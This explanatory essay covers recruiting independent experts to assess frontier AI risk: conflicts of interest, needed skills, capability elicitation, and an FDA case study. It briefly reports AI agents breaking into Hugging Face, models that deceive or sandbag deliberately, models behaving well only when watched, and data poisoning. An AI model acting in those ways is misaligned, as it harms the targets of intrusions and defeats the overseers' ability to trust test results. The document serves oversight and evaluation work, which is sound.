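# Recruiting independent experts to assess AI risk

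## What independent AI risk assessment is, and what counts as an industry tie

In independent AI risk assessment, people or organisations outside a frontier developer test and review its AI systems or review its safety practices. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that make the most capable general-purpose systems. Most assessors so far are small nonprofits and research firms, though academics and government bodies do the work too.

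Journalists and legislators usually write "evaluator" or "auditor" instead, but the words differ slightly in meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for any activity that includes either. It defines an audit as a stricter kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard.

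### What assessors do

The best-known part of the job is testing models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the system can do, such as whether it can hack a computer. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

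Assessors also review developers' own risk reports and tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report that Anthropic wrote about itself. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce), the nonprofit research lab Transluce describes its agreement to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, mainly to examine whether OpenAI's internal tests would catch a model that deceives or manipulates people.

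Assessors can also examine the company as a whole, including who decides that a model is safe enough to release and how well the company guards it against theft. Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors cannot answer these questions by testing a model in isolation, partly because a model can do harm while only the developer's own staff are using it.

Finally, assessors investigate incidents. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated afterwards. According to Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site but ended up with six. They had so much material that they gave much of the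 analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers run many of the same tests. In 2024, a reporter for Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* watched an Anthropic employee launch a thousand copies of a model instructed to break into simulated targets and steal data. In-house testers have access to the models, the records and the colleagues who built the systems. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, judged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation at the time. It still concluded that internal evaluation was unlikely to be sufficient, because companies may be more lenient with themselves than an outsider would be.

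Brundage and colleagues describe two problems with companies assessing their own risks. The first is blind spots. A close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, and it may lack expertise in a field such as virology. The second is incentives. A company racing for capability, speed and market share also decides when its own product is too dangerous to sell, which they call a structural conflict of interest. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the assessor Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints a company can easily reason its way into cutting things short to stay in the race. Developers concede at least the first problem. In *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI credits outside assessors with protecting against "self-confirmation".

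There is some evidence that outside assessors are useful. Brundage and colleagues point to testing by British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The developers might have found these problems themselves, but outside testing still has a better record than taking a company's word.

Outsiders are more believable than insiders but know less. Embedded assessment is an attempt to fix this by having outsiders work inside the developer, with access close to that of an employee. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes assessors who observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Apollo Research is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months, under terms described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will learn far more than they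 could from outside, but they will also spend those months among the people whose work they are judging.

### Independence, objectivity and competence

People who argue about assessors tend to confuse independence, objectivity and competence. Independence is freedom from ties to the company under assessment. Objectivity is freedom from bias, meaning the assessor's findings follow the evidence. Competence is the ability to do the work.

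An invented example shows how much they can differ. A team of 12 people has 20 business days to assess one frontier developer, and three candidates apply to join the team.

The first is a retired accountant who has never worked for an AI company, owns no shares in one and knows nobody who does. He is independent but neither impartial nor qualified, because he decided years ago that the whole industry is a fraud and he does not know how to test a model.

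The second ran the developer's press office until last year and still owns stock in the company, so she is not independent. She is objective, in that she would report a damning result as readily as a flattering one, but she lacks the expertise to tell a sound experiment from a flawed one.

The third team member is at least as competent as anyone else on the team, and he built half of the developer's testing software. He hopes to work for the developer again, and he settles every doubtful result in its favour.

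A real case shows why a missing quality does not drag the others down with it. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, an exercise that PYMNTS describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both teams plainly had the skill, and direct rivals are about as far from independent as anyone can get. Yet Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were aligned as well as its own or better, which is not what a rival gains from saying. (It had a reason to be polite, too, since OpenAI was marking Anthropic's work at the same time. One gracious finding proves little.)

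Of the three qualities, objectivity matters most to the finding and is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe bias directly. An employer can test competence, and anyone can look up a job history or ask for a list of shares. Rules about assessors therefore mostly focus on industry ties as a proxy for bias.

An assessor has a conflict of interest when an industry tie gives them a reason to favour or disfavour the company being assessed, whether or not it changes the finding. The press officer in the invented team has a conflict of interest even though her reports are honest. So does someone who left the company in anger or holds shares in its competitor, because they have a reason to find fault.

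Independence is also a matter of both fact and appearance. An assessor may be free of any influence and still look compromised to a reasonable outsider. METR has a test of appearance for its own staff, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a critique of the whole field. The test is to list every potential conflict of the people on the assessment and what each of them contributed, then ask whether a reasonable person with no link to METR would have materially less trust in the result if METR published all of it. This is a good question, but insiders have to guess what an outsider would think.

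### The kinds of tie

An industry tie is any link to a frontier developer that could sway an assessor. Both people and organisations can have one.

| Kind of tie | In a person | In an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Past employment | Worked or consulted for the developer | Its founders or managers came from the developer |
| Expected employment | Has a job offer, or hopes for one | The developer may want to buy it |
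| Shares | Owns stock or options, or a close relative does | Owns stock, or lives on gifts from someone who does |
| Fees and grants | Takes consulting fees or a research grant | Charges for the assessment, or sells the developer something else |
| Free computing or model access | Needs the developer's models for personal research | Cannot do its main work without them |
| Personal relationships | Has a partner, relative or close friend on the staff | Its leaders have such relationships, or it shares an office with the developer's staff |
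| Shared professional circles | Belongs to the same movement or social scene | Draws on the same donors and the same pool of recruits |

Past employment is the easiest industry tie to spot. Page Hedley, who heads the assessor Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and Bak-Coleman considers that path typical of the field. Expected employment is much harder to spot, because an assessor may only be hoping for an industry job.

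A second critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), concerns AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman says the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an assessment organisation with money from their father, an investor in the company. Halfway through the assessment, his sister offers him a job at the company for four times his salary. He also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is harsh. The scenario is exaggerated, but none of the conflicts in it is unusual.

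An assessor can have a tie to an AI company without being paid by it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to keep relations "cordial", because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing and supplies the devices and workspace. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that assessors say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

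Needing a developer's permission to see unreleased models may be the most troublesome industry tie. Assessors can sell shares or turn down a job, but they can't avoid this tie if their work requires seeing those models and developers decide who gets access.

Personal relationships are another kind of tie, and METR has again been more open about them than most. It disclosed that some people directly involved in one assessment had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

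Shared professional circles are the loosest tie and draw the most public abuse. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports attacks on some assessors for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good and has long worried about AI. Bak-Coleman has mapped how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up assessors, and staff move among the companies, charities and assessors. He asks how readers would feel about the same links if the companies were BP and Shell.

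That is hard to answer as a point about appearance, but it is weaker evidence of influence, because a map of links shows who could pressure whom, not whether anyone did. Bak-Coleman himself says he is writing about structure, not anyone's intentions. Sharing opinions with some of a company's staff is also different from owing the company something. Many people in these circles think AI could kill everyone, a belief that seems unlikely to make them lenient toward a developer.

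Ties that belong to a person need a different remedy from ties that belong to an organisation. If one member of the invented team is married to an engineer at the developer, that member can step aside and the other 11 can carry on. If the team's employer depends on the developer, replacing members doesn't remove the tie. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's new assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He adds that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic picked as an embedded assessor, also helps sell Anthropic's tools to businesses.

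Assessors themselves have proposed minimum conditions aimed at this second kind of tie. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that no frontier developer own or govern an embedded assessor or have other significant business with it, and that no reward depend on the findings. A person's past job or marriage falls under a vaguer request to disclose and mitigate conflicts.

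Government assessors avoid most of these ties but have political ones. Staff at a US Commerce Department centre for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For years this was a concern for specialists, but that changed after the Hugging Face break-in and a series of admissions about similar incidents, including an attack on an Australian government website. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

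In response, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in September to admitting embedded assessors. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. California passed laws on the subject, and nearly 30 countries backed a statement calling for independent evaluations.

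Delivery has been uneven. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). On 16 November OpenAI named its four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Many safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

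The pressure continued into December. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei published a second essay, this time on what AI legislation should contain. A bill before Congress would place outside assessors inside frontier developers.

Many people now want independent experts, and want them soon. Robin Bloomfield told NPR that these experts are hard to find because an assessment needs people with expertise, and "that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with those of the companies. Bloomfield founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government.

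Miranda Bogen, whose career Broadband Breakfast traces in *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), fits the description. She co-wrote research showing that Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased results. She later led responsible-AI strategy at Facebook's parent company, Meta, where her work included measuring bias in its products, and she now runs an AI governance lab at a Washington nonprofit. A rule against former employees would keep her off any assessment of Meta, and the assessors would lose what she learned there about how the company tests itself.

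## Deciding which expertise an assessment needs

How much the assessors would lose without someone like Bogen depends on the task. Her years at Meta would help a lot if they needed someone who knows how a large company runs its internal tests, but not at all if they needed someone to judge whether a model gives good advice on growing cells.

It makes sense to list the jobs in an assessment before looking at candidates. For each job, whoever is staffing the assessment can ask whether experience inside a frontier developer is required, useful or irrelevant. They can ask separately whether the job needs experience with AI at all, because many people have worked on AI for years without working for a frontier developer.

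Published lists of skills help a little. Brundage and colleagues set a minimum of deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and want further specialists for subjects such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Hardly anyone has all of these skills, so the guidelines on AI system security in *Expected AI Expertise for External Assessors* apply to the combined team. An organisation that lacks a skill can subcontract, as long as a lead assessor is responsible for the whole assessment.

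Nobody has settled what makes an assessor qualified. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, still call AI assurance (checking AI systems and vouching for them) an "emerging field". Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, wants policymakers to prioritise a skills framework for assurance workers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own test for whether an assessor is qualified.

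The scope of an assessment determines most of the expertise it needs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own work from those that probe its claims by different methods. Assessors who confirm a developer's work repeat its tests and check its reasoning, so they mostly need people who can read an experiment critically. Those who use different methods need people who can build new tests.

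The expertise needed depends just as much on which harms the team assesses. In a September 2026 paper, Bogen and co-authors note that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, Broadband Breakfast reports. A team looking for discrimination would want a civil rights lawyer rather than a virologist.

### Biology and chemistry

AI specialists can build a test on almost any subject, but they need virology experts to write good virology questions and check the answers. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, such experts wrote and reviewed questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. They left out explicitly hazardous material.

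The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an AI model called Beam, states that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Human experts scored 21.1% on the other 107. Without that figure for comparison, a reader would mistake a model's score of 40% for a poor result.

Models generally do better than that. On a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, every model in the Beam report beat the human experts, scoring from 48.3% to 61%. According to the report, the virology test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

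*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that put 153 people in a laboratory to see whether AI helped them. The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, and one of the paper's senior authors came from METR.

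An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers removed. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocol or training in laboratory technique, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

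Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through the procedures, leading on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI lowered the chance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

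This result is much less alarming than those of the written tests, but it doesn't rule out a risk. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also more than a year old now, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

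For staffing, what matters is who made the trial possible. It took people who can run a laboratory, people who can design a randomised trial, and advisers on virology, biosecurity and national security. Very little of it required knowing how a frontier developer works. (Industry was not absent, however. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a seat each on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.)

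The trial also illustrates the risk of relying on expert opinion alone. Subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Growing cells was easier than expected, and assembling DNA was harder.

The hypothetical team can't repeat an eight-week trial in 20 business days, but its two biologists can write new questions, mark the answers and judge how far the published trial applies to a newer model. They aren't qualified to assess chemical weapons, and the team has no chemist, so it must either subcontract one or leave chemistry out of its conclusions.

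### Elicitation

Surprisingly, models that scored well on tests did little to help people in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. They also suggest that the participants, who had four hours of training in using AI, could not use the models to their full potential. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though one difficulty of growing cells is judging by eye whether they are healthy. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users.

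Elicitation is the technical work of getting an AI system to show the most it can do in a test. For a test of hacking ability, it goes roughly like this:

1. The engineers obtain a suitable version of the model. The public version may refuse to hack anything, and a refusal measures the safeguards instead of the ability behind them.
2. They connect the model to the tools a real attacker would give it, such as a command line, a place to keep notes, and software that lets it carry out a long task in steps.
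3. They write the instructions, try other wordings and add worked examples.
4. They allow enough computing, time and attempts.
5. They read the records of failed runs and look for causes that have little to do with ability, such as a badly formatted command or a tool that crashed.
6. They fix those problems and run the test again, until further changes stop raising the score.

With enough access, they may also train the model further on similar tasks.

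Small choices in how a test is run, such as the number of attempts, can change the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but over 20 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can see when an attack has worked, and who loses little by failing, would be willing to try 20 times.

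That is why weak elicitation understates danger. If a model does something dangerous in a fair test, then it can do it. If it fails, either it can't do it or the testers didn't find out how to make it, and the two look the same in a table of results. A model may even underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. (Scores can err upwards too, for example when a model has seen the questions in training, but a good elicitation engineer will look for that as well.)

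METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that call for tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, and that set conditions for halting development or release if protections fall short. If a test misses an ability, the report is misleading, and nobody checks whether the protections against that ability are good enough for development or release to continue.

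Assessors do not always need the strongest elicitation. Hong and colleagues measured what novices would achieve with the models, so the novices' clumsy use was part of the result. An assessor who wants to know what a skilled group could do needs the highest score available. Both are legitimate measurements, but a report is wrong if it presents the novices' result as the limit of the model's ability.

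Experience at the developer is useful for this job because a former employee may know which tools the model trained with and which quirks can waste a week of work. But it isn't required, because people at assessors, universities and smaller companies can learn elicitation by working with models every day. They must learn it before the assessment, though. If the three elicitation engineers on the invented team spent their first five days learning to run the model properly, the team would lose 15 of their 60 working days.

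### How models are trained

It is hard for someone who has never trained a large model to judge whether the model on the test machine is the one customers will get, whether the test questions ended up in the training data, or whether training could have taught the model to behave well only when it seems to be under test.

Brundage and colleagues want assessors to verify that the tested system matches the one in use, and to consider planting "canary data" in their tests. Canary data is distinctive text that can later reveal whether a developer trained a model on the test material. An outsider can plant it easily, but would find it much harder to notice that something is missing from a developer's training records, or to recognize that an engineer's reassuring explanation makes no sense.

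This is the only job on the hypothetical team that nearly requires experience inside a frontier developer. Academics usually train much smaller models, and few people outside the industry have seen a full-scale training run. A former employee of a different developer might be suitable, but could have an interest in a rival's failure. The team needs one person with this experience, for a narrow technical task.

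### Computer security

Security specialists examine both how well the company protects its models from theft and tampering and how much harm a hacker could do with the models.

The skills needed to protect a company predate frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors can draw on the established trade of penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems. Someone who has spent ten years testing banks' security this way can look for a route to a model's files without having worked in AI. To assess the model's own hacking ability, a security specialist builds realistic targets and judges whether an attack that worked in the test would work on a real network, while elicitation engineers run the model.

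Specialists may miss problems that span their fields. A penetration tester may never have dealt with data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change how a model behaves. A training engineer may understand the effect on the model but not how an intruder would reach the data. Brundage and colleagues want the lead assessor to see the results of both kinds of work and check for such gaps. On the hypothetical team, the security specialists and the training engineer should examine data poisoning together.

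### Statistics, safety engineering and governance

The statistician decides how many times to run a test and what the team may conclude from it. Failing a task 20 times out of 20 doesn't prove that a model can't do it, because a model with a success rate of nearly 14% would still fail all 20 attempts about one time in 20. AI agents are harder to test because they take many steps and may work together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described the situation to NPR as "a mess" and said that broadening a test from one model to a system to several agents adds sources of variance.

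The laboratory trial got much of its credibility from practices that are common in medicine and require no background in AI, such as random assignment and not telling the people who score results which group each participant was in. The researchers also registered their plan before the participants started work. A hospital statistician would insist on writing down what counts as success before seeing any results, which is just as useful when assessing a model.

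A safety engineer can judge how far test results apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Engineers who have worked on aircraft or nuclear plants are used to this problem. They treat a test as one part of an argument that the whole system is safe, then look for the assumption that, if false, would undermine the argument. For example, if a developer relies on a filter and on staff watching for misuse, the engineer asks what could disable both at once.

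Safety engineers expect approvals to expire. Brundage and colleagues note that in aviation, an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes in a way that breaks the approval's requirements. An AI model may change much more often than an airline, so the safety engineer should state which changes would make the assessment outdated.

The governance reviewer examines how the company makes decisions by reading records, interviewing staff, and finding out who can stop a release and whether they ever have. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues for assessing both the process and its outcomes at every stage of a system's life, with the people involved at that stage. Someone who has audited banks or hospitals will know that a committee can formally exist without ever blocking anything.

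Reviewing a developer's governance is probably the worst job to give one of its former employees, because the reviewer has to judge named people, some of whom may be old friends or enemies, whereas an engineer who tests a model is judging software. But a former employee would know where to look, and might know that the real decisions happen in a chat channel instead of the committee. It's better to let the former employee suggest whom to interview and have someone else do the interviewing.

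### The 12 posts

For the invented team of 12, the judgements come out like this:

| Job | Posts | Experience inside a frontier developer | Open to someone who never worked in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead assessor | 1 | Useful | No |
| Elicitation engineer | 3 | Useful | No |
| Engineer who knows training | 1 | Required | No |
| Biologist | 2 | Irrelevant | Yes |
| Security specialist | 2 | Useful | Yes |
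| Statistician | 1 | Irrelevant | Yes |
| Safety engineer | 1 | Irrelevant | Yes |
| Governance reviewer | 1 | Useful | Yes |

Seven of the 12 posts can go to people who have never worked in AI. Four others require experience with AI, though not necessarily at a frontier developer, and the last requires a former employee of one.

The expertise the lead assessor needs is the most debatable of these. A veteran accident investigator might be better than any AI researcher at asking awkward questions and writing a report that people can understand, and could be an excellent choice for a six-month assessment. But in 20 business days, the lead has to decide almost at once whether the elicitation is good enough and which of the developer's explanations to accept. Someone new to AI would have to rely on someone else's judgment for both.

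An assessment this short can take on seven newcomers only because they don't each have to work alone. The biologist writes the questions, an elicitation engineer puts them to the model, the biologist marks the answers, and the statistician says how many runs are enough. None of them has to master the others' work, but they do need to understand each other, so the newcomers should have a few days of briefing before the 20 days begin.

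### Asking for developer experience everywhere, or nowhere

Requiring "experience at a frontier AI company" in every job description would be a mistake. It would exclude most virologists, hospital statisticians and nuclear engineers, who are better at their jobs than the people who would replace them. It would also give the hypothetical team 12 members with industry ties when the work requires only one.

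A team like that may share the industry's assumptions too. IQT Labs, which audits AI tools, warns in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that many data scientists are biased in favour of AI models, and that auditors with similar backgrounds can put consensus ahead of legitimate concerns. It added designers and legal specialists to its own audit teams and says this definitely helped. That is only its opinion of its own work, but it's plausible.

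The opposite mistake is to require no developer experience from anyone on the team, in the hope of perfect independence. Twelve people with no ties to the developer and no practice in elicitation might test the public version of a model, see it refuse some tasks and fail the rest, and report that the danger is low. The developer is unlikely to correct them. This mistake is the more dangerous one, because people will trust an incompetent team with no ties more readily than a team full of insiders.

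Readers of evaluation reports often can't tell what expertise the evaluators had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports from developers and outside organisations. Twelve gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, and only three described their background, such as their record of doing this work. In the eight that gave no details of expertise, a low score could mean that the model was harmless or that the testers didn't know how to use it.

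## How many qualified people have no industry ties

Those 12 posts are harder to fill if the people must also be free of industry ties. It's difficult to say how much harder, because there is no good public list of people who can assess a frontier model, let alone one that includes their past employers. The evidence for AI is a rough count of organisations and a few staff numbers. Medicine has better evidence, from a study in which researchers looked for people to replace experts who had industry ties.

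### Assessors and their staff

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate that Andrew Freedman gave NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed assessors.

Most of these organisations are small. CNBC (2026) reported that METR, one of the best known, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. In late November, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, in addition to its leadership and policy teams.

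METR's 25 technical staff are already busy with embedded work at Anthropic and OpenAI and a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss of control. If all six employees METR sent to Anthropic are technical staff, Anthropic alone is taking up about a quarter of the team.

Some assessors are growing fast. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. But Vals AI measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, which is very different from assessing whether a model could help someone make a virus. Freedman's few dozen organisations probably include many that could not take on the invented team's assignment.

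A generous ceiling is easy to work out. Forty organisations with 50 staff each would have 2,000 people between them, including the bookkeepers. Since most assessors are smaller than METR, the real total is probably much lower. The leading developers employ thousands of people, so one of them may outnumber all the private assessors combined. (The ceiling leaves out government assessors, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Office.)

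That comparison overstates the problem, because many of a developer's employees work in sales or recruitment, and assessment doesn't require one assessor for every engineer. There are also very few developers to assess. The European Commission expects the safety chapter of its code of practice for AI to concern only a "small number" of companies. A few dozen organisations could be enough to assess them if those organisations had the right people available at the right time.

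Figures on where new AI PhD graduates work also wouldn't show how many qualified people have no industry ties. Some graduates counted as working in industry may be at hospitals or carmakers and have no tie to a frontier developer, while some at universities may own shares in Anthropic's investors or consult for OpenAI. The figures would leave out the many good elicitation engineers who don't have a PhD.

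### People who work elsewhere

Counting assessment organisations also misses qualified people who work elsewhere. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can act as evaluators too. If she is right, the shortage of evaluators is smaller than that count suggests.

This argument works for most of the hypothetical team. Seven of its 12 posts are open to people who have never worked in AI, and universities and hospitals employ many biologists and statisticians. A lead assessor should be able to find a statistician with no industry ties.

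The case for recruiting academics is weaker when the work requires elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model. Some academics practise it every week, but many study questions that don't require it with the newest models. Brundage and colleagues include people from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and MIT, so there is plenty of academic interest in auditing. But someone can write well about auditing without being able to run a hacking test. Academics may also have industry ties, and few can drop their teaching for a month.

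Public agencies are not a separate source of experts either. The AI Office gets technical help on loss of control from METR, and the UK institute partners with METR and funds it. Adding up the staff of all three would overstate the number of independent sources of expertise.

### An invented calculation

Suppose that 400 people in the world can do elicitation well enough to work on a frontier assessment. Half of them have not worked for a frontier developer recently, which leaves 200. Of those, 60% own no shares in one, which leaves 120. Finally, 15% of those are available when the assessment starts:

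400 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 18

The invented team needs three elicitation engineers, so 18 people are enough for six such teams. Every number here is made up, but the calculation shows which changes would help:

| Change | People left | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 |
| Accept people who own shares | 30 | 10 |
| Accept recent employees of developers | 36 | 12 |
| Double availability to 30% | 36 | 12 |

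Doubling the share of people who are available would add as many experts as dropping the employment rule, without including anyone with an industry tie, so it is the better place to start. In this example, 30% of the 400 people pass the two conflict rules, but only 15% of the remaining 120 are available. The conflict rules remove more people (280, compared with 102) only because they are applied to a larger group. Much of the debate about staffing is nevertheless over how strict those rules should be.

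Developers and assessors can also change how many experts are available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release. Hardly anyone with a job can clear their calendar that quickly. Three months' notice and better pay would help.

A serious weakness of this calculation is that it treats the conditions as independent, when they are almost certainly related. Developers often pay staff partly in shares, so recent employees are more likely to own some. Suppose only 20% of the 200 recent employees own no shares. Accepting recent employees then adds 40 people, of whom six are available. The number of available people rises from 18 to 24 rather than to 36, and the number of teams rises from six to eight.

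Availability may also depend on industry ties. Someone who has just left a developer may have a few free months, while an academic without ties has classes to teach. If people without ties were half as available as the calculation assumes, only nine would remain. Most of the real pass rates have not been measured, so any figure for the number of qualified people without ties is a guess.

Banning all former employees of AI developers would leave almost no engineers who know how these companies train models, even with long notice. The only useful question is therefore which former employees to accept.

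### What happened when the FDA looked for replacements

Panels of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs. Drug companies want the same experts as consultants and speakers, and researchers call this the "shared pool dilemma". In the 2000s the FDA could grant a waiver to a panel member with a financial conflict, for instance because it needed that person's expertise. Critics argued that equally good experts without conflicts were available.

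The FDA paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to study this question. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, began with 124 standing members who served at 16 panel meetings, 32 of whom had waivers.

For each member, the researchers collected four numbers: total years of experience, years of clinical experience, publications, and the h-index. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) They put each number on a scale from 0 to 1 with this formula:

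(member's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then averaged the four results to get each member's expertise score. Members with waivers scored 0.40 on average and members without them 0.31, a statistically significant difference. A member would need about 260 more publications to close that gap through publications alone. So members with conflicts were more distinguished on average than their colleagues, contrary to what critics may have thought. The median conflict was worth $14,500, and there was no clear link between the size of a conflict and the member's expertise.

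The researchers next looked for people who could replace the 17 members with waivers at the four meetings that had the most waivers. They searched publication databases and university websites for others in the same fields. They looked closely at about 212 experts and kept 70, which took roughly 88 hours. These 70 candidates had an average score of 0.54, well above that of the members they might replace, though the researchers had to leave clinical experience out of the candidates' scores.

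FDA staff then read the candidates' papers for declarations of financial interests. Thirty-two candidates had declared a conflict and 30 had stated they had none. The other eight had indirect company funding or no information about their interests. The 30 with no declared conflict could in theory fill every seat except one in pharmacology.

The results varied a lot by field. Five of the seven biostatisticians reported no conflicts, compared with only one of the six endocrinologists and two of the 12 pharmacologists. An overall figure for the shortage would have hidden these differences, as it would in AI, where biologists and elicitation engineers come from very different pools.

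Ackerley and colleagues also tested the search by having the FDA run it on the 17 members with waivers, all of whom had known conflicts. It found declared conflicts for only 11. Three of the other six had stated in print that they had none. Their statements may have been honest, because the FDA's rules count some interests that journals may not ask about, such as shares that a person's employer holds.

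It's possible to make a rough correction. If the search missed conflicts among the candidates at the same rate, the 32 declared conflicts imply that about 49 of the 70 had one, including about nine of the 30 who looked clean. That leaves 21 people for 17 seats, which sounds sufficient until one looks at the fields. Clinical pharmacology, endocrinology and lung disease each had one seat to fill and one clean candidate. With these odds, the chance that all three candidates were really free of conflicts is only about 36%. (A miss rate from 17 people is shaky, so none of this is precise.)

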